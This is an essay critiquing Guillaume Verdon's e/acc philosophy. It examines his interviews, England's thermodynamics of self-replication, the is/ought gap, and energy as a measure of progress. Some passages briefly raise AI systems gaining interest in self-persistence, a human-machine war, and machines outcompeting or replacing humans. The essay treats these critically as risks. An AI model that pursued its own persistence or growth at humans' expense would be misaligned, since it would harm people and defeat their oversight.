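In the same answer, Verdon said a science-fiction catastrophe was much less likely than "the darkest timeline," in which a few companies and a government keep AI for themselves and use it to control everyone else. There is plenty of historical evidence that people with too much power do terrible things. His fear also counts against the charge of indifference, since the victims he has in mind are human beings. He told Manifold that he would "rather die" than let such a future happen.

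Fridman asked whether an AI might become the dictator. Verdon answered at 01:07:09 that a single central intelligence has never been the best way to run anything, because it can't take in enough information, and that companies and natural systems use layers of local control instead. That may be true, but human dictators have the same weakness and he still fears them. He fears them because a government doesn't have to be efficient to seize power and hurt people, but an AI wouldn't have to be efficient to do that either.

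Verdon proposes spreading AI widely, through open-source models and many rival developers, so that nobody gets too far ahead. This would make it harder for one company or government to rule everyone, but it might also intensify the competition that Hendrycks thinks will push people aside. Anyone worried about both dangers has to weigh them against each other, which Verdon can't do while he declines to say how large the danger from competition is.

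### A more direct answer in 2026

The physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts Manifold, interviewed Verdon in Berkeley for a documentary called *Machine God*. Hsu is sympathetic to Verdon but put the objection more sharply than Fridman had. He asked what Verdon would say to someone attached to "this ape body" who insists that "if humans go away, nothing can compensate me for that."

Verdon said he understood the feeling and attributed it to evolution, which favours creatures that want their genes and ideas to persist. He advised stepping outside the game to see it as a whole. He wanted a "substrate-agnostic morality" and was interested in aligning human culture with the persistence of machines, as well as machines with people.

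An evolutionary explanation doesn't make the feeling mistaken, though. Evolution also explains why parents love their children, and nobody thinks they should stop. Verdon's own wish for civilization to last presumably has a similar origin.

He then described several possible futures. Humans could stay biological and unchanged, in which case they would "progressively become low fitness and die out". They could alter their genes quickly, perhaps with help from AI, or merge with machines. There would also be purely synthetic minds with no tie to humanity. He expected all of these to happen and said, "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening".

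This is the closest he comes to a direct answer, and critics could easily read too much into it. He expected the different paths to exist side by side, so he wasn't saying he would be content for AI to kill everyone. He also seems to be at peace because he thinks nobody can stop the process, and people can be at peace with something they don't want, as many are with their own death. In the same interview he said he wanted a "symbiotic outcome" and hoped to avoid "unnecessary suffering on the way there". He told people who believe in the biological substrate to "accelerate it", for instance by using AI to improve human biology.

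Still, in 2023 Verdon pictured the people who stay as they are returning to the forest, and he now expects them to die out. Hsu had just told him that some people would see the disappearance of humans as a loss nothing could make up for, and Verdon didn't say he would regret it himself.

Hsu raised the objection again, this time on behalf of people who would veto any future in which "the little ape-like thing goes away". Verdon replied that one must "accelerate or die", and that human genes would drift even if we shut down every machine. He is right about genetic drift, but the comparison is poor because drift is slow and every generation raises the next, whereas people who lose a competition with machines may leave nobody behind.

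Verdon also said that current AI systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence", but that if that changed, people who wanted to unplug them and bomb data centres might provoke a war between humans and machines. He blamed the doomers for making such a war more likely. But if he believes they could provoke one, he can't also believe that the risk from AI is zero.

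## Does the growth principle protect human beings?

The basic value of e/acc, the growth principle, is that civilization's growth in energy use and intelligence is good and people should speed it up. If Verdon is right that people will merge with AI and markets will keep it safe, growth and human survival may never conflict. But nobody can guarantee that, and a principle protects people only if it still favours them when something else would grow faster. Verdon presents the principle as a lesson from physics, so this section first considers how much of it physics supports.

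### The thermodynamic argument

The argument starts from dissipative adaptation, a theory the physicist Jeremy England developed at MIT. A system dissipates free energy, which is energy that can do work, by turning it into waste heat. This raises entropy, roughly the amount of disorder in the system and its surroundings. England proposed that when an outside source keeps supplying energy to matter, as the sun does to the Earth, the matter can drift into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy.

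Verdon and bayeslord build on this in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They describe life, intelligence, companies and capitalism as ways of doing this, so in their view a growing civilization continues a process older than the first cell. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the process.

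England's own calculations concern something much smaller. One bacterium regularly becomes two, but nobody has ever seen two turn back into one bacterium and some food. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, used this one-sidedness to work out the least entropy that anything must produce when it copies itself:

βΔ*q* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*)

Here *g* is the rate at which each individual makes copies, and *δ* is the rate at which a new copy falls apart into the exact ingredients it came from. Δ*q* is the heat that making one copy releases. β is one divided by the temperature, in units that make βΔ*q* the entropy added to the surroundings, and Δ*s* is the change in entropy inside the system. The left side is the total entropy that making one copy produces, and the right side is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the copying rate to the decay rate. Making a copy must produce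 at least 6.9 units of entropy if copying is a thousand times faster than decay, and at least 13.8 if it is a million times faster.

The formula also sets a ceiling on growth that rises exponentially with the entropy produced. But a replicator can produce a lot of entropy and still grow far more slowly than the ceiling allows. England himself noted that thermodynamics might allow the bacterium *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster than it does while giving off the same heat.

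England also found that the longer a molecule lasts, the more heat it must release to copy itself at a given speed. One RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour has a half-life of about four years, so copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole. The actual reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that the same reaction would have to release 16, so it couldn't copy DNA at that speed. England concluded that a replicator can sometimes outcompete others by being simpler and quicker to fall apart. This weakens the case for expecting the same physics to favour "greater and smarter civilizations".

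Other physicists take the formula seriously but don't agree on what it shows about living things. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the underlying relation differently and found that it rests on "serious physical ideas", but he thought the biological discussion deserved further scrutiny. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, is more critical. He argues that a population growing exponentially can't also decay back into its original ingredients at a steady rate per individual. Real organisms instead break down into waste, a separate process with no fixed connection to the energy dissipated in copying.

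The difference greatly changes the minimum calculated for *E. coli*. England had estimated that the bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum heat, but he treated decay as the spontaneous breakup of all the proteins in a cell. When Kolchinsky used the rate at which the bacteria actually die, the minimum came to 7.6 units of entropy, while a dividing cell produces about 330 billion. The inequality still holds, but a minimum so far below the actual figure is of almost no use to a biologist.

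We can infer even less from England's theory about civilizations, which don't copy themselves at a rate *g* or dissolve into their ingredients at a rate *δ*. Cities, like bacteria, need energy to grow, but it doesn't follow that civilizations tend to grow or that those using more energy will replace the others. Torres points out in Truthdig that Verdon, not England, extended the theory to economics.

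Dissipative adaptation is broader than the 2013 formula, but it doesn't close the gap. A commenter under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, quotes England's 2015 warning that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time". The post accepts England's mathematics but disputes e/acc's use of it. More dissipation makes an outcome more likely only if other things are equal, and they rarely are, because the outcome also depends on how stable an arrangement of matter is and how easily matter can reach it. Mercury receives about as much total sunlight as the Earth and turns it into heat without any life. The theory also applies to systems driven by an outside source, and the universe as a whole has no known outside source.

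The post also points out that if the aim were to produce entropy, it would be best to throw everything into a black hole, which creates far more entropy than living things could with the same matter. Verdon and bayeslord could sensibly answer that they want civilizations to convert free energy "to utility", and a black hole is no use to anyone. But "utility" is not a quantity in England's equations, so someone has to decide what counts as useful, and to whom.

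### From "is" to "ought"

Torres argues that even if the physics were right and the universe did favour growing civilizations, Verdon would still be confusing what *is* the case with what *ought* to be, a fallacy Torres says any philosophy undergraduate would spot. David Hume made the underlying point in the eighteenth century when he argued that you can't work out what to do from facts alone, because you also need some view about what is good. A reader who commented under the *Notes* imagined a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, because the will of the universe is that her nutrients should feed younger organisms. The doctor then spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. His explanation may be true, but by Hume's argument it would not be enough to justify refusing treatment.

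Verdon came close to answering this on the Lex Fridman Podcast, when Fridman asked whether people should be wary of reducing human experience to an equation. At 02:31:12 he said the theory was only "a statistical statement about the future" and that we are not on rails. He then compared it to gravity, which people must obey whether they believe in it or not, and said that "thermodynamics is there whether we like it or not".

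A civilization that chose to grow slowly would obey thermodynamics just as fully as one that grew as fast as it could. Physical laws also don't make growth good, just as gravity doesn't make falling good. People build railings to prevent falls. The LessWrong post adds that someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to fall. If people can choose between accelerating and slowing down, then the tendency toward growth isn't much like gravity.

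The statistical reply makes the theory more believable but less useful as a guide to action. If growth is only likely, people have a choice and need a reason to choose growth. Verdon plainly believes they have a choice, since he started a movement to influence it.

A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, reports that e/acc supporters accused of this fallacy tend to reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. Even if that were true, it wouldn't make the outcome good. Everyone dies eventually, but we still think doctors do something worthwhile when they postpone death.

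A cleverer defence is that values evolve too. Cultures that prize growth will outlast cultures that don't, so eventually almost everyone will think growth is good. But this only predicts which values will be popular, and bad values can be popular. If a brutal empire conquered the world and rewrote the schoolbooks, its values would become popular too.

Verdon could give a better answer, because he doesn't rely on physics alone. At 01:49:43 he told Fridman that the process which produced us "is good and we should keep it going", and he called this the core thesis of e/acc. Adding this value judgment means he no longer derives an "ought" from an "is" alone, which greatly weakens Torres's objection. But his moral conclusion then depends entirely on that judgment, and he needs some reason for it other than thermodynamics.

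Verdon finds the process of growth beautiful, thinks life has to grow in order to survive, and says at 01:46:15 that we have a responsibility to extend the process "because that's the process that brought us here". The appeal to our origins is hard to accept as it stands, since the same process also produced smallpox. It is also hard to reconcile with indifference to human extinction, because if the process deserves our loyalty for producing us, then presumably it matters whether we continue to exist.

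### Energy as the measure of progress

When Fridman asked about effective altruism, Verdon explained what he wants to increase. He said that effective altruism and e/acc were both trying to do good but disagreed about the "loss function", the quantity that a learning algorithm tries to minimize (02:29:04). He said effective altruists count units of pleasure and suffering. He thinks this leads people to worry about the pain of farmed shrimp, or to settle for wireheading (stimulating the brain to feel good while nothing else in life goes well). E/acc instead measures progress by physical energy, which he considers objective and says "cannot be gamed".

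Many effective altruists would reject this description, since the movement doesn't require anyone to believe that pleasure is all that matters. Still, Verdon has a point about wireheading. Most people wouldn't want to spend their lives in a blissful stupor. He is also right that energy is easier to measure than happiness, and people with access to very little energy usually live worse lives.

Energy use is an easy measure to game. A government could double its country's score by building power stations to heat the desert. An LED bulb gives as much light as an incandescent bulb for a fraction of the electricity, so its invention counts as a slight decline on this measure. A wireheaded population would score very well if its machines used enough power. A commenter on the LessWrong post compared counting energy spent to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write.

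To see what the measure implies for human beings, take a formula that the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed for the Kardashev scale:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10

*P* is the power a civilization uses, in watts. In one possible future, people and AI live together and use 10^16 watts, which gives a score of 1.00. In another, everyone has died and machines alone use 2 × 10^16 watts, which gives 1.03. If energy is the only measure of progress, the second future is better. This comparison is a test of the principle, not a forecast, and Verdon has never endorsed the second future.

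Human bodies add almost nothing to the measure. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of us use about 800 billion watts, less than a hundredth of one percent of the first civilization's power. If everyone in it died and the machines kept running, its score would fall by less than 0.00001.

Only a separate value placed on human beings can reverse the ranking. Verdon may well hold such a value, since he said in the same answer that both movements want to "ensure humanity flourishes". But he didn't say how much weight he gives it when it conflicts with growth. If human survival were worth half a point on Sagan's scale, machines would have to use 100,000 times as much power to make up for losing us. That is a lot of protection, but a large enough gain in power would still outweigh any fixed value placed on human survival.

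At 00:53:10, Verdon told Fridman that we will converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth". This was a prediction, and he expected that configuration to include augmented humans, but it might not. Human beings take about twenty years to raise and educate, while a company can copy a trained AI in minutes. Farmers kept millions of horses to pull ploughs, then kept far fewer after the tractor arrived, even though farming continued to grow. If growth is good in itself and humans turn out to be like the horses, the growth principle gives no reason to regret their decline.

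### Would conscious minds win?

The LessWrong post adds that the best replicator might be a "mindless paperclipper", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Verdon and bayeslord need to rule out such a replicator, because their principle would lead to the universe without consciousness that they most want to avoid if unconscious machines grew fastest.

Verdon and bayeslord answer that such "zombies" would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. Their only support is an earlier line in which consciousness is "posited" as what intelligence becomes beyond a certain scale, through "a simple phase transition". Physicists can say why a phase transition such as the freezing of water happens, and at what temperature, but Verdon and bayeslord don't say how much intelligence produces consciousness, or how anyone could tell that it had appeared.

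The two claims also fit together poorly. If every sufficiently intelligent machine becomes conscious, there will be no highly intelligent zombies to lose the competition. If such zombies are possible, consciousness must help conscious machines outcompete them, and the founders need to explain how. A zombie that designed chips and negotiated contracts as well as a conscious machine would earn just as much, and if consciousness used extra energy, the zombie would have the advantage.

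The best evidence on their side is that evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness is useful for something. But evolution had to work with slow nerve cells and bodies that need food. Engineers don't have those limits and may get the same results without consciousness, just as they built aeroplanes that don't flap their wings. Chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks the programs are conscious.

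In a 2025 article in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that intelligence and consciousness can exist without each other. He also argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, so computation alone may not be enough to produce it. Many philosophers disagree with him about computation. But if he is right, people could make AI far more intelligent without making it conscious, and moving intelligence off the "biological substrate" might destroy the consciousness that the founders want to preserve.

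If they are right that conscious minds always beat zombies, that would be very good for consciousness, but not necessarily for human beings. Conscious machines might beat humans too, and nothing in the argument gives humans an advantage over them.

### Growth as a means

A defender of e/acc could repair the principle by treating growth as a means to human flourishing. People need energy for hospitals, heating and clean water, and a richer civilization can cure more diseases and support more people. On this view, growth is good because it benefits people, and growth that killed everyone would fail at its purpose. The repair fits the goal of human flourishing in "What the F* is e/acc?" and Verdon's remark about ensuring that humanity flourishes.

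Most of the e/acc programme would survive. Its supporters could still campaign for nuclear power, open-source AI and space settlements, and still distrust regulators. They could even keep substrate neutrality and care about conscious machines, as long as they also cared about human beings and refused to sacrifice them.

But effective accelerationists would have to stop treating energy as the measure of progress and use it only as a rough indicator, to be ignored whenever it didn't match how people were doing. They would have to stop appealing to the will of the universe, because the purpose of growth can't be derived from thermodynamics. They would also have to accept that slowing down is sometimes right, which would be the most awkward concession for a movement named after acceleration. If a particular kind of AI were likely enough to kill everyone, their own principle would require them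 not to build it, and their disagreement with the "doomers" would be about how likely that is.

Verdon told Fridman that e/acc is a thin framework and that he welcomes forks. He mentioned one by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, which he described as looking for a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. So he could hardly object if someone else made this repair. But to make it himself, he would have to change the core thesis from "the process is good" to "the process is good when it is good for us".
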